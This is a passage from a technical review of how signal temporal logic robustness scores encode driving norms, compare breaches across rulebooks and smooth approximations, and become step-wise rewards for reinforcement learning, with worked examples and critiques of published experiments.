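Gressenbuch and Althoff deal with the mixed units by dividing each margin by a fixed range and clipping the result to between −1 and 1. They suggest taking the ranges from sensors or from a model of how the vehicle moves. They use 200 m for distances along the road, 20 m for distances across it, 69.44 m/s for speed and π for angles.

These ranges determine how breaches of different norms compare. Ten metres of missing distance becomes 0.05, the same as 12.5 km/h of excess speed or one metre sideways. These equivalences do not come from traffic law. Gressenbuch and Althoff needed inputs for neural networks that predict violations. A rough common scale may be good enough for that, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two breaches is worse.

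The scale also affects the score of the safe-distance rule on its own. Because "if A then B" means "not A, or B", the score at any moment is

$$\max(-\text{same lane},\; -\text{in front},\; \text{recent cut-in},\; \text{safe distance}),$$

where each name stands for that part's score. During a breach all four numbers are negative, and the maximum picks the one closest to zero. The table applies the constructed margins to the two cars above, both driving straight at 30 m/s with no recent cut-in. The safe distance is 11.1 m.

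| Gap (m) | Missing distance (m) | Rule's score in metres | Rule's score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.003 |
| 8 | 3.1 | −0.85 | −0.016 |
| 5.5 | 5.6 | −0.85 | −0.028 |
| 2 | 9.1 | −0.85 | −0.010 |

In metres, the score stops falling at −0.85 because the car in front is only 0.85 m from the lane boundary, where it would look like a cut-in. After rescaling, the score gets worse until the gap is about half the safe distance, then improves as the cars get closer, because "in front" is now the condition closest to changing. The formula for dangerous driving situations in the previous section had the same flaw. The verdict is correct in every row, but a gap of 2 m scores as a milder breach than a gap of 8 m.

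A designer can avoid this by setting the violation score to the missing distance when the premise is true and to zero otherwise. The score is then no longer the robustness degree of the full formula, and it doesn't show how close the rule is to applying. The agent can also still escape the norm by making its premise false, for example by changing lanes.

### Replacing distance with prediction

*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) replaces the constructed margins with one procedure for every predicate. The procedure estimates how likely the predicate is to keep its current truth value over the next 1.5 seconds.

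1. Check whether the predicate is true or false now.
2. Sample 1,000 ways in which the car could move. Each sample draws a final speed, sideways position and sideways speed at random, and a smooth curve joins them to the car's present state. Discard any movement the car could not physically make. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths.
3. At every step of 0.04 seconds, find the share of samples in which the predicate has the same truth value as now. The average of these shares is $P$.
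4. Rescale $P$ using the lowest and highest values in the data, and add a minus sign if the predicate is false now:

$$\rho^{\text{MP}} = \pm\,\frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}.$$

The score is scaled separately for true and false cases, using the extremes of $P$ in each. When cars were too close to the vehicle ahead, $P$ ranged from 0 to 0.78. If a car is too close now and, averaged over the time steps, is still too close in 39% of its sampled futures, its score is −0.39/0.78, or −0.5.

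The sampling is slow, and on the road the other vehicles' future movements are unknown. The researchers therefore trained a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar known cases, to estimate the score from present speeds, positions and distances. Each estimate takes about four milliseconds. If the estimate's sign contradicts the predicate's actual truth value, they set the estimate to zero to keep the score sound.

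The new method was tested on highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways, with Gressenbuch and Althoff's margins as the baseline. On 1,000 random data points, the baseline scores for "same lane" spanned 0.47 out of a possible 2, and the new scores spanned 1.96. The baseline's 20 m range has to cover vehicles many lanes apart, so ordinary values end up near zero. The new score also depends on the vehicles' relative speed, which the baseline leaves out for this predicate.

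However, step 4 automatically produces part of the wider span, because it stretches whatever values occur in the data. When the predicate "brakes abruptly" was true, $P$ ranged from 0.387 to 0.415, and step 4 stretches those roughly three percentage points over the whole interval from 0 to 1. When the car was keeping a safe distance, the same interval covers 80 percentage points. The relative scales of the norms' margins are still arbitrary, but they now depend on the dataset.

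Lin and colleagues also put the score into a trajectory planner, which generates many possible trajectories and picks the highest-ranked one that avoids a collision. A higher score for keeping a safe distance, not braking needlessly and observing the speed limit improved a trajectory's ranking. They ran the planner on 100 recorded scenarios and compared its choices with what the human drivers had done. With the new score, 88.23% of the planned trajectories scored higher than the human ones, compared with 53.95% with the baseline margins. The average improvement was similar, at 51.84% with the new score and 48.08% with the baseline.

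The researchers conclude that their planner clearly outperforms both the human drivers and the baseline. But each version of the planner was judged by the score it had been optimized to raise, and the human drivers were not trying to raise either score. The comparison does not count how many rules each planner broke, which would have provided a shared measure. In one scenario, both planners braked where the human driver had ended up too close to the car ahead, and the baseline version braked harder. Lin and colleagues later used the new score to guide the search for repairs to planned trajectories, partly to avoid tuning margins by hand.

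A breach gets a worse score if randomly chosen manoeuvres are unlikely to end it within 1.5 seconds. This is relevant to danger, since a car closing in on the one ahead scores worse than a car falling back at the same distance. But the score measures how persistent a breach is, and a brief breach can still be serious.

### Combining several norms

A driver has to follow many norms at once. STL joins them with "and", which takes the minimum of their robustness scores, so only the worst breach counts. A weighted sum instead weights each violation score by the norm's importance and adds them all up. Adding robustness scores rather than violation scores would let good behaviour under one norm cancel a breach of another. For example, 0.5 for lane keeping and −0.3 for distance add up to 0.2, which is positive even though the driver broke the distance norm.

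The third method is a rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule $r$ gives a trajectory $x$ a violation score $r(x)$, which is zero if the trajectory follows the rule. The score does not have to come from STL. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they suggest the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

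A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority order. Two rules may have equal rank, or the order may leave them unranked against each other. A trajectory $x$ is at least as good as a trajectory $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a rule } r' \text{ of higher priority than } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

Trajectory $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, it does better on a more important rule. It is strictly better if $y$ is not also at least as good as $x$. If the rules form a single ranked list, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The highest-ranked rule on which the trajectories differ determines which is better, and lower-ranked rules don't matter.

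Suppose two cars both exceed the speed limit by 25 km/h. Car A is also 10 m short of the safe distance and strays 1 m over a lane marking. Car B stays in its lane but is 16 m short of the safe distance. The table uses Gressenbuch and Althoff's ranges and lists the norms from highest to lowest priority.

| | Car A | Car B | Better car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 0.05 | 0.08 | |
| Speed limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | |
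| Lane keeping | 0.05 | 0 | |
| Minimum | −0.10 | −0.10 | neither |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.20 | 0.18 | B |
| Rulebook | | | A |

The minimum depends only on the speeding, which is the same for both cars. The sum ranks car B higher because that car broke one fewer norm. The rulebook ranks car A higher because it does better on safe distance, and the other norms don't affect that ranking. Doubling the weight of safe distance would reverse the sum's ranking, giving 0.25 for car A and 0.26 for car B.

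A rulebook compares trajectories' violation scores only within the same rule, so it doesn't need to weigh metres against kilometres per hour, and rescaling a rule's score cannot change the ranking. However, the smallest difference on a higher-priority rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. Car A would still have ranked higher if it had come 15.9 m short of the safe distance and crossed three lanes. A rulebook also produces a ranking rather than a number, so a learning agent cannot use it directly as a reward.

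Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, soften the strict order by grouping rules into classes of equal priority. Within a class, they compare two trajectories by each one's largest violation score, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their example, lane keeping and the speed limit share a class, and a trajectory whose worst score there is 0.1 beats one whose worst score is 0.4. Comparing worst scores is equivalent to taking the minimum within each class, so it again requires an exchange rate between rules, such as how much speeding counts as equal to a given lane departure.

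Someone still has to decide the priorities, and the law usually settles only some of them, as Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, a vessel may have to hold its course for a ship overtaking it and also turn to give way to another crossing its path. The rules put avoiding a collision first but don't specify which of the two duties takes priority. A rulebook can leave such a pair unranked, which makes some trajectories incomparable. With a weighted sum, a designer has to choose weights for both anyway, and Lercher and colleagues object that changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to audit. Whether people rank driving behaviour the way a rulebook does is a separate, empirical question.

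### Norms that resist

Some vague terms only need a threshold. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed, which already refers to a difference in speed. Esterle and colleagues report that courts have set the minimum difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and they use the same figure for cars.

"Without good reason" is harder, because it requires judging whether a reason is good. Gressenbuch and Althoff's rule against needless braking lets a driver brake harder than 2 m/s² only if the car ahead is too close or is braking about as hard. A driver who brakes sharply for debris on an empty motorway therefore breaks the rule. More exceptions would help, but nobody can list every good reason in advance. The natural margin also measures how hard the driver braked rather than how poor the reason was. A duty to be considerate requires a similar judgment, and it lacks even a quantity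 such as braking rate from which to compute a margin.

Other norms depend on intention. On German motorways, a driver should not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle ahead is about to join it from an access ramp. Maierhofer and colleagues translate "about to enter" as "later enters". If the other driver means to join but gives up because someone has taken the space, the formula is not violated. Censi and colleagues exclude intentions on principle and define behaviour by what an observer can measure. This makes rules checkable, but they can't distinguish a deliberate breach from a careless one.

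A third group of norms has no underlying ordered quantity. Where a lane ends, German law requires vehicles to merge alternately, one from each lane. Esterle and colleagues express this as a condition on which car is directly ahead of which after the merge. The cars are either in the right order or not, so there is no degree of compliance to measure. STL can score such a norm as 1 or −1, but the score only shows whether the norm was met, and taking a minimum across norms would still compare that score with margins in metres.

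If a norm lacks a predicate, a learned classifier can supply one. Censi and colleagues allow violation scores to be learned from data. For example, people could label recordings of driving as considerate or inconsiderate, and a model could learn to estimate the probability $p$ that a new recording is considerate. The predicate is then $p \ge 0.5$ and its margin is $p - 0.5$, which STL can combine like any other margin.

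This margin measures how confident the classifier is, not how bad the behaviour was. Almost everyone might agree that a driver who fails to let someone merge is being slightly inconsiderate, which would give a $p$ of 0.02 and a margin of −0.48. A far more dangerous manoeuvre that might have had a good reason could get a $p$ of 0.4 and a margin of only −0.1. Training on ratings of seriousness would fix this, but then the measure of seriousness would come from the raters rather than from STL.

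The guarantees also weaken. A negative score now means that the classifier predicts a breach, and its size measures how far the classifier's output can move before that prediction changes. A small change in the driving could still move the output that far. Lin and colleagues could correct their Gaussian process whenever its sign was wrong, because each of their predicates had a formal definition to check it against. "Considerate" needed a classifier because it has no such definition, so the classifier's sign can't be corrected in this way.

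## What do smooth approximations change?

In the five-second drive, the speed norm's robustness of −3 depended only on the third of the speed margins 4, 2, −3, 1 and 3. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each margin, is therefore (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). "Eventually" has the same limitation, because its robustness depends only on the best moment.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. It is most severe when margins are tied. If a car drives at 53 km/h for all five readings, slowing down at four of them leaves the score at −3. An agent that explores through small random changes will seldom find one that raises the score. The score also has no well-defined gradient at a tie, because raising one of the tied margins has no effect but lowering it lowers the score.

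Kinks are mainly a problem for planners that have a model of the system and follow the gradient of the score. Planners with a model can sometimes find exact solutions without a gradient, but Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, point out that the computing time then grows exponentially with the number of predicates and time steps. Many reinforcement learning methods never differentiate the reward, so shadowing affects them more directly than kinks do. Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, argue that smoothness helps these methods too, because abrupt changes in reward destabilise learning. However, the standard score changes abruptly only in slope, not in value.

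### Log-sum-exp

The best-known smooth approximation replaces the maximum and minimum of $m$ numbers with

$$
\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_m) = \frac{\ln\left(e^{\beta a_1} + \dots + e^{\beta a_m}\right)}{\beta},
\qquad
\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_m) = -\frac{\ln\left(e^{-\beta a_1} + \dots + e^{-\beta a_m}\right)}{\beta}.
$$

Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, credit Pant, Abbas and Mangharam with using it to smooth robustness. Every number contributes to the sum, but the exponential makes the most extreme one count most. The parameter $\beta > 0$ sets the sharpness. The sum in the first formula is at least as large as its largest term and at most $m$ times that term, so

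$$
0 \le \widetilde{\max} - \max \le \frac{\ln m}{\beta},
\qquad
0 \le \min - \widetilde{\min} \le \frac{\ln m}{\beta}.
$$

With $\beta = 1$, the five speed margins give

$$
-\ln\left(e^{-4} + e^{-2} + e^{3} + e^{-1} + e^{-3}\right) \approx -3.03.
$$

The score is close to the true minimum, but about 97% of the gradient still goes to the third reading and 2% to the fourth, which has the next-lowest margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the third reading gets 30% and each of the others gets between 15% and 20%, but the score falls to about −15.

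The right sharpness also depends on the units, because $\beta$ multiplies the margins. Switching from kilometres per hour to metres per second divides every speed margin by 3.6, so $\beta = 1$ then smooths as heavily as $\beta \approx 0.28$ did before.

The error is largest when all the numbers are equal, which is common in steady driving. Suppose a car drives at 49 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for 60 seconds, with one reading per second. Every margin is 1, but with $\beta = 1$ the smooth minimum is $1 - \ln 60$, or about −3.09. This driver never broke the limit but scores slightly worse than the driver who broke it in the five-second drive.

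### A broken norm that scores as kept

The smooth maximum errs in the other direction. Suppose a car has to stop at a sign, and a reading of 0.5 km/h or less at any of the next three seconds counts as a stop. The car rolls through at 0.6 km/h, so it misses all three chances by 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, its score is

$$
\frac{1}{5}\ln\left(3e^{-0.5}\right) \approx 0.12,
$$

which is positive although the car never stopped. In general, $m$ equal misses of size $\delta$ score $\ln(m)/\beta - \delta$, so here the score is positive for any miss smaller than about 0.22 km/h. Raising $\beta$ above 11 would correct the score for this car, but with thirty readings instead of three it would have to be above 34.

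Gilpin and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping log-sum-exp for the minimum and using a weighted average for the maximum:

$$
\widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_m) = \frac{\sum_i a_i e^{k a_i}}{\sum_i e^{k a_i}}.
$$

The parameter $k > 0$ gives more weight to larger numbers. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the rolling car scores exactly −0.1.

Both replacements can now only lower the score. Gilpin and colleagues use this to prove that their measure is sound, meaning that any signal with a positive smooth score satisfies the formula. The proof covers signals sampled at discrete times and formulas with finite time windows. It assumes that negation applies only to single predicates, but any formula can be rewritten in that form. They also prove that, for any signal and any tolerance, the smooth score stays within that tolerance of the true robustness once both sharpness parameters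 are large enough.

A negative score does not prove a violation. The driver who stays at 49 km/h for a minute keeps the norm but still gets −3.09. For a planner, the only effect is excessive caution, since it may reject some good plans but never accepts a bad one. The error matters more if we use the negative part as a violation score, because we then penalize a driver who kept the norm. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, propose a measure with the opposite guarantee, under which a negative score proves a violation. They intend it for finding faults in a system, where a false alarm is the worse mistake. The measure swaps the two kinds of approximation, using a weighted average for the minimum and log-sum-exp for the maximum. The steady driver then scores 1, but the rolling car again appears to have stopped.

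The weighted average can also lower the score when a driver comes closer to complying. Suppose a driver can meet a rule in either of two ways and misses them by 1 and 3. With $k = 1$, the score is −1.24. If the driver improves the weaker option so that it misses by only 2, the score falls to −1.27, because that option now has more weight in the average.

### Scores that count more moments

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that a score for "and" cannot be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent at once. Idempotent means that combining equal margins gives that same margin. If one margin is zero and the other is positive, the combined score must be zero, because a sound score changes sign when the first margin crosses zero. So, starting from the point where both margins are zero, the score stays flat as either margin rises alone. If the score is smooth there, it must also stay nearly flat when both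 rise together by a small amount, but idempotence requires it to rise by exactly that amount.

Log-sum-exp gives up soundness and idempotence. Other scores make different compromises, and they also change which violations count as worse.

**Arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness** comes from Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, gives its full definition. It first rescales all margins to between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", it then combines $m$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_m$ as follows:

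$$
\text{AGM}(r_1,\dots,r_m) =
\begin{cases}
\sqrt[m]{\prod_i (1 + r_i)} - 1 & \text{if every } r_i > 0, \\[4pt]
\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \min(r_i, 0) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

AGM defines "or" and "eventually" as mirror images of "and" and "always". A positive score means the norm was kept, and a negative score means it was broken. When a driver keeps the norm, every moment affects the score. Ahmad compares two robots that must stay 1 m away from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 m away throughout, while the other stays 5 m away except for one moment at 1.01 m. Their standard robustness is the same, but AGM gives the second robot a higher score.

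When a driver breaks an "always" norm, AGM averages the shortfall over the whole window, counting moments of compliance as zero. Five seconds at 53 km/h in a 50 zone therefore get the same score as one second at 65. The same breach also gets a milder score in a longer recording. One second at 53 scores −0.6 km/h over five readings but −0.05 km/h over sixty. The score can also jump at the boundary between compliance and violation. If one rescaled margin is 0.5 and the other is barely above zero, AGM is about 0.22, but it drops to 0 as soon as the second margin reaches zero.

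Haghighi and colleagues developed **cumulative robustness**, which changes the "eventually" operator to add up the margins at all the moments when the condition holds. In their example, a signal must be between 1 and 3 at some point in ten time steps. Two signals both have a standard robustness of 1, but their cumulative robustness is 2.5 and 7.5. The second scores higher because it enters the range sooner and stays there longer.

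Haghighi and colleagues keep separate totals for the satisfying and violating parts of a signal, because otherwise the two would cancel out. If the positive total is above zero, the signal satisfies the formula. But the positive total is zero for every violation, so it can't be used to rank violations or guide an agent toward reducing one. The negative total reflects the violating parts, but its sign doesn't determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. They therefore start with ordinary smoothed robustness and switch to the positive total only after they have found a satisfying trajectory.

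**The shadow-lifting metric** of Varnai and Dimarogonas stays closer to the minimum. When the lowest margin $\rho_{\min}$ is negative, the score for "and" is

$$
\rho_{\min}\,\frac{\sum_i e^{(1+\nu)\tilde\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}},
\qquad
\tilde\rho_i = \frac{\rho_i - \rho_{\min}}{\rho_{\min}}.
$$

When all margins are positive, the score is a weighted average that favours the lowest. Its sign matches that of the lowest margin, and a larger $\nu$ brings the score closer to that minimum. Because $\tilde\rho_i$ is a ratio, $\nu$ does not need adjusting if we multiply all the margins by the same constant. All moments count, but those with margins close to the lowest count most, so a deep breach remains worse than a long shallow one.

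The metric is meant to ensure that improving any one part of a conjunction raises the score, but it guarantees this only where all the parts are equal. Suppose a car has a speed margin of −3 and a gap margin of −3, with $\nu = 3$. If the gap margin improves to −2, the score rises from −3 to about −2.77, but if it improves further to 0, the score falls back to about −2.91. A driver who fully corrects the gap scores worse than one who corrects a third of it. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that such reversals must occur in any score with all the properties they require, including soundness, idempotence and smoothness away from ties.

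**Smoothened summation subtraction (SSS)**, by Singh and Saha, gives up soundness in order to be smooth. For $m$ scores it is

$$
\frac{\sum_i \rho_i - \delta\,\mathrm{erf}(\mu\delta)}{m},
$$

where $\delta$ is a smoothed difference between the highest and lowest scores, and the error function erf rises from 0 towards 1. When the scores are far apart, this amounts to dropping the highest, counting the lowest twice and dividing the total by $m$. With their setting of $\mu = 0.3$, the speed margins in the five-second drive score about 0.004, which is positive although the car broke the limit. If the car had driven 10 km/h slower at the other four readings, the score would have been 6. Slow driving at other times can therefore make up for speeding.

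The table shows these scores for four drives of five readings each, with a limit of 50 km/h. In the drives with a single breach, the car travels at 49 km/h for the other four readings. AGM scores are converted back to km/h.

| Score | 49 throughout | 53 once | 53 throughout | 60 once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 1 | −3 | −3 | −10 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 1$ | −0.61 | −3.07 | −4.61 | −10.00 |
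| AGM | 1 | −0.60 | −3 | −2 |
| Shadow-lifting, $\nu = 3$ | 1 | −2.85 | −3 | −9.14 |
| SSS, $\mu = 0.3$ | 1 | −0.53 | −3 | −3.40 |

All four alternatives rank five seconds at 53 km/h as worse than one second at that speed, which the standard score cannot do. Only AGM also ranks it as worse than one second at 60 km/h. Choosing a formula therefore sets the trade-off between duration and severity, even if the designer only wanted a usable gradient.

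### Comparisons in reinforcement learning

Varnai and Dimarogonas tested three scores on one task. A simulated robot had to visit two small regions at least once every four seconds, and its top speed left little time to spare. The learning method could also use a controller that guided the robot towards the regions. They ran the training 25 times for each score and level of guidance, and counted how often the method found a feasible solution.

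| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Shadow-lifting | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among the successful runs, agents trained on the shadow-lifting metric satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than those trained on standard robustness. Without guidance, however, agents trained on standard robustness succeeded in 21 of 25 runs, and those trained on the shadow-lifting metric in 15. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that AGM did poorly because their learning method handles jumps poorly.

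A broader comparison first appeared in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Saha, 2022). Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots to move forward, using five different scores as the reward. For example, the Hopper, a one-legged robot, had to exceed a forward speed of 0.5 at some point in each window of 15 time steps and stay upright throughout a window of 20. They tested each controller 100 times. The table shows the average distance covered and, in brackets, the number of tests in which the robot met the safety part of its formula. The HalfCheetah had no safety requirement.

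| Robot | Standard | AGM | Log-sum-exp | Shadow-lifting | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 12.7 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 40.0 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
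| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 18.4 (100) | 2.3 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

All six robots travelled farthest with SSS. It had no clear safety advantage over standard robustness, since both met the safety requirement in at least 99 of 100 tests on every robot that had one. Controllers trained with SSS had the highest average standard robustness on the HalfCheetah, but those trained with standard robustness scored higher than SSS on the Walker (0.71 against 0.59) and slightly higher on the Ant and Humanoid.

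Distance travelled also doesn't quite measure what the formulas require. The Swimmer trained on standard robustness drifted backwards, yet its average robustness of 0.37 tied with SSS for the highest. Its formula requires forward speed at only one moment in each window, so a robot can satisfy it without moving forward overall. SSS gives extra reward for speed well above the threshold, which makes it better suited to racing than to norm compliance.

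SSS's lead may be overstated, because Singh and Saha tuned its parameters on the Hopper but took the other scores' parameters from earlier papers. For log-sum-exp they used $\beta = 1$, which allows a smoothing error of up to $\ln 21 \approx 3$ over the Hopper's 21-step safety window, while the margin for the robot's angle can never exceed 1. Log-sum-exp's poor results may therefore reflect this choice of $\beta$ more than the method. Their AGM results are also hard to interpret. AGM lies between −1 and 1 by definition, but they report a value of −2.01 in an example, which suggests that their implementation differs from the definition.

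The 100 tests of each controller measure how consistently it performs, but not how much the results would change if the training were repeated. That variation may be large. In the journal version, Singh and Saha report two distances for the HalfCheetah trained on SSS for a million steps, 542 in one table and 416 in another. The second figure would put SSS behind the shadow-lifting metric.

Singh and Saha defend the unsound sign of SSS by arguing that a reward only has to steer the agent towards better behaviour. A strict rule and a relaxed one can teach the same behaviour, even if the agent's final score is negative under one and positive under the other. Another of their experiments casts doubt on this defence. When they raised the Hopper's forward-movement threshold from 0.5 to 1, its distance fell from 20.7 to about zero, and the robot failed the safety requirement in all 100 tests. They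 say the higher threshold forces the robot to hop so fast that it falls, but this robot hardly moved. In the standard version of the benchmark, an episode ends when the Hopper falls, so an agent that receives a negative reward at every step may do best by falling immediately. If that happened here, the sign of the reward strongly affected what the agent learned.

Planning experiments do not consistently favour one measure either. Gilpin and colleagues planned routes for a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle and visit two regions. The average standard robustness was 0.17 with their own measure, −0.12 with log-sum-exp and −5.47 with AGM, although they ran AGM with different optimisation software. In Ahmad's work on a similar task, a planner guided by AGM found a route that met the requirements, while one guided by standard robustness failed. Haghighi and colleagues planned control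 signals for a system that had to keep moving between two regions, then added random disturbances. The system still met its requirement 44.9% of the time with cumulative robustness, compared with 10.5% with smoothed standard robustness. The plans made with cumulative robustness left more room for error because they aimed for the middle of each region and stayed there. This helps a system keep a rule more securely, but cumulative robustness does not rank the ways of breaking one.

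## How does a score for a whole trajectory become a reward at each step?

Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward after every action, but robustness scores a whole trajectory and can depend on what happened earlier in it. The agent also adds up its rewards, whereas robustness is calculated using minimums and maximums.

### Why not pay the margin at every step?

Suppose two cars drive in a 50 km/h zone for five seconds, and each receives its speed margin as a reward every second.

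| | Speeds (km/h) | Margins | Sum | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 49, 49, 49, 49, 49 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Car B | 40, 40, 40, 40, 60 | 10, 10, 10, 10, −10 | 30 | −10 |

Robustness ranks car A higher, but an agent trained on the sum would learn to drive like car B, because the reward for driving slowly offsets speeding later.

We could stop this by giving no reward for compliance and penalizing only the excess. That ranks these two cars correctly, but it fails for rules that need to be met only once. Suppose a car must slow to 0.5 km/h or less at some point. One car drives at 20, 10, 0, 20 and 30 km/h, so it complies, yet its penalties add up to 78. Another violates the rule by driving at 5 km/h for all five steps, and its penalties add up to only 22.5.

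*Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) illustrates the dependence on history with an agent that moves along a line. Every four consecutive readings of its position must include one in the region from −2.5 to 0 and one in the region from 0 to 2.5. The agent is now at 1.5. If its last four positions were −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it has to return to the lower region immediately. If they were −1.5, −2.5, −0.5 and 1.5, it can stay where it is. An agent that observes only its current position cannot tell these cases apart.

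### One reward at the end

The simplest solution is to give no reward until the episode ends and then give the robustness of the whole trajectory, so the return is exactly the robustness. Li and colleagues did this in 2016 with truncated linear temporal logic, a relative of STL in which time windows are optional. A designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge therefore doesn't have to guess how many seconds each movement should take.

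The drawback is that a single number has to guide hundreds of actions. Their learning method runs a batch of trajectories and weights each one by $e^{R/\eta}$, where $R$ is its robustness and $\eta$ controls how strongly the weighting favours the best trajectories. It then moves the policy towards the weighted average. Every action in a trajectory gets the same weight, so a collision at the end also lowers the weight of good early moves.

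Li and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm with three joints. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. In the harder one, it had to visit three goals in order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. One gave points for goals and penalties for obstacles, and the other was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by a systematic search. The distance reward did about as well as robustness on the easier task. On the harder task it did much worse, and the arm learned nothing useful from the points reward.

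They also trained the bread-placing robot, which had to reach the toaster's slot without hitting anything and open its gripper at the right moment. After 80 rounds of ten attempts, the robot trained on robustness succeeded in all ten test trials. With a hand-written reward, it didn't learn when to let go. This result is a count of successes, so unlike the learning curves, it doesn't rely on robustness to measure performance.

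During training, Li and colleagues removed the toaster and let the arm pass through the space where the toaster would have stood, with a penalty that grew the deeper the arm went. In their experience, this works better than ending the attempt at the first contact.

### Remembering recent states

A few months earlier, Aksaray and colleagues had found a way to reward the agent at every step. Their method covers rules of the form "always $\varphi$" or "eventually $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ has a limited time window. The state is just enough of the agent's recent history to score $\varphi$. In the example with two regions, that is the last four positions.

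The agent can then score $\varphi$ at every step, but the outer "always" or "eventually" still takes a minimum or maximum over all those scores. Log-sum-exp approximates both with the logarithm of a sum. Aksaray and colleagues drop the logarithm and pay one term of the sum at each step:

$$
R =
\begin{cases}
-e^{-\beta\rho} & \text{for "always } \varphi\text{"},\\
e^{\beta\rho} & \text{for "eventually } \varphi\text{"},
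\end{cases}
$$

where $\rho$ is the score of $\varphi$ for the most recent stretch.

This reward determines how long a small speeding violation must last to be as bad as a brief large one. With $\beta = 1$ and speeds in km/h, one second at 53 in a 50 zone adds a penalty of about 20, and one second at 60 adds about 22,000, so a second at 60 is as bad as 18 minutes at 53. With $\beta = 0.1$, a second at 60 is only as bad as two seconds at 53, but a second at a legal 49 then adds two-thirds the penalty of a second at 53.

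Aksaray and colleagues claim that if the sum has $n$ terms, the expected robustness of a policy learned with this reward is within $\ln(n)/\beta$ of the best possible. Their proof assumes that a policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average logarithm of the sum. This is true if each policy always produces the same trajectory, but the assumption can fail when outcomes are random.

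For example, suppose the rule is a 50 km/h limit that covers a single reading, so the guaranteed gap is zero, and let $\beta = 1$. One policy always drives at 52 km/h. Another drives at 49 on 80% of trips and at 54 on the rest. Their average robustness is −2 and 0, so the agent should learn the second policy. But their average rewards are about −7.4 and −11.2, so it learns the first, which breaks the limit on every trip. Raising $\beta$ should tighten the guarantee, but it also strengthens this preference.

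The experiments used small grids in which the agent moved in its intended direction 93% of the time. In the harder experiment, the agent had to keep alternating between two cells. After 2,000 training episodes, it satisfied the rule in 93.6% of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2% for an agent whose reward depended only on whether each stretch complied.

The main drawback is the amount of history the agent must remember. The grid had only 16 cells, but there were 676 possible three-step histories. With ten readings per second, a rule with a 30-second window would require the agent to remember 301 readings. Ikemoto and Ushio later used neural networks to handle continuous positions and actions, but their agent still stores the history. Reward machines, described below, now offer a more compact memory.

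### Scoring short stretches

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) objects that a reward at the end of an episode affects every state in it equally. Its method records a short slice of the trajectory, then gives each step in the slice its own reward. For a rule "always $\varphi$", this reward is the score of $\varphi$ from that step to the end of the slice. The agent learns with a short delay, and its state stays the same size.

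However, the method drops the outer operator, so "always $\varphi$" and "eventually $\varphi$" produce the same rewards, which the agent adds up. For a speed limit, this brings back the problem from the start of this section, where car B gets 30 and car A gets 5. The method does not guarantee that a higher return means better compliance.

One experiment used the cart-pole task, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The usual reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on its track, so an agent can get the full reward while drifting slowly sideways. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh wrote a stricter rule that also required the cart to come almost to rest at some point. The agent trained on this rule learned to balance the pole for longer early in training.

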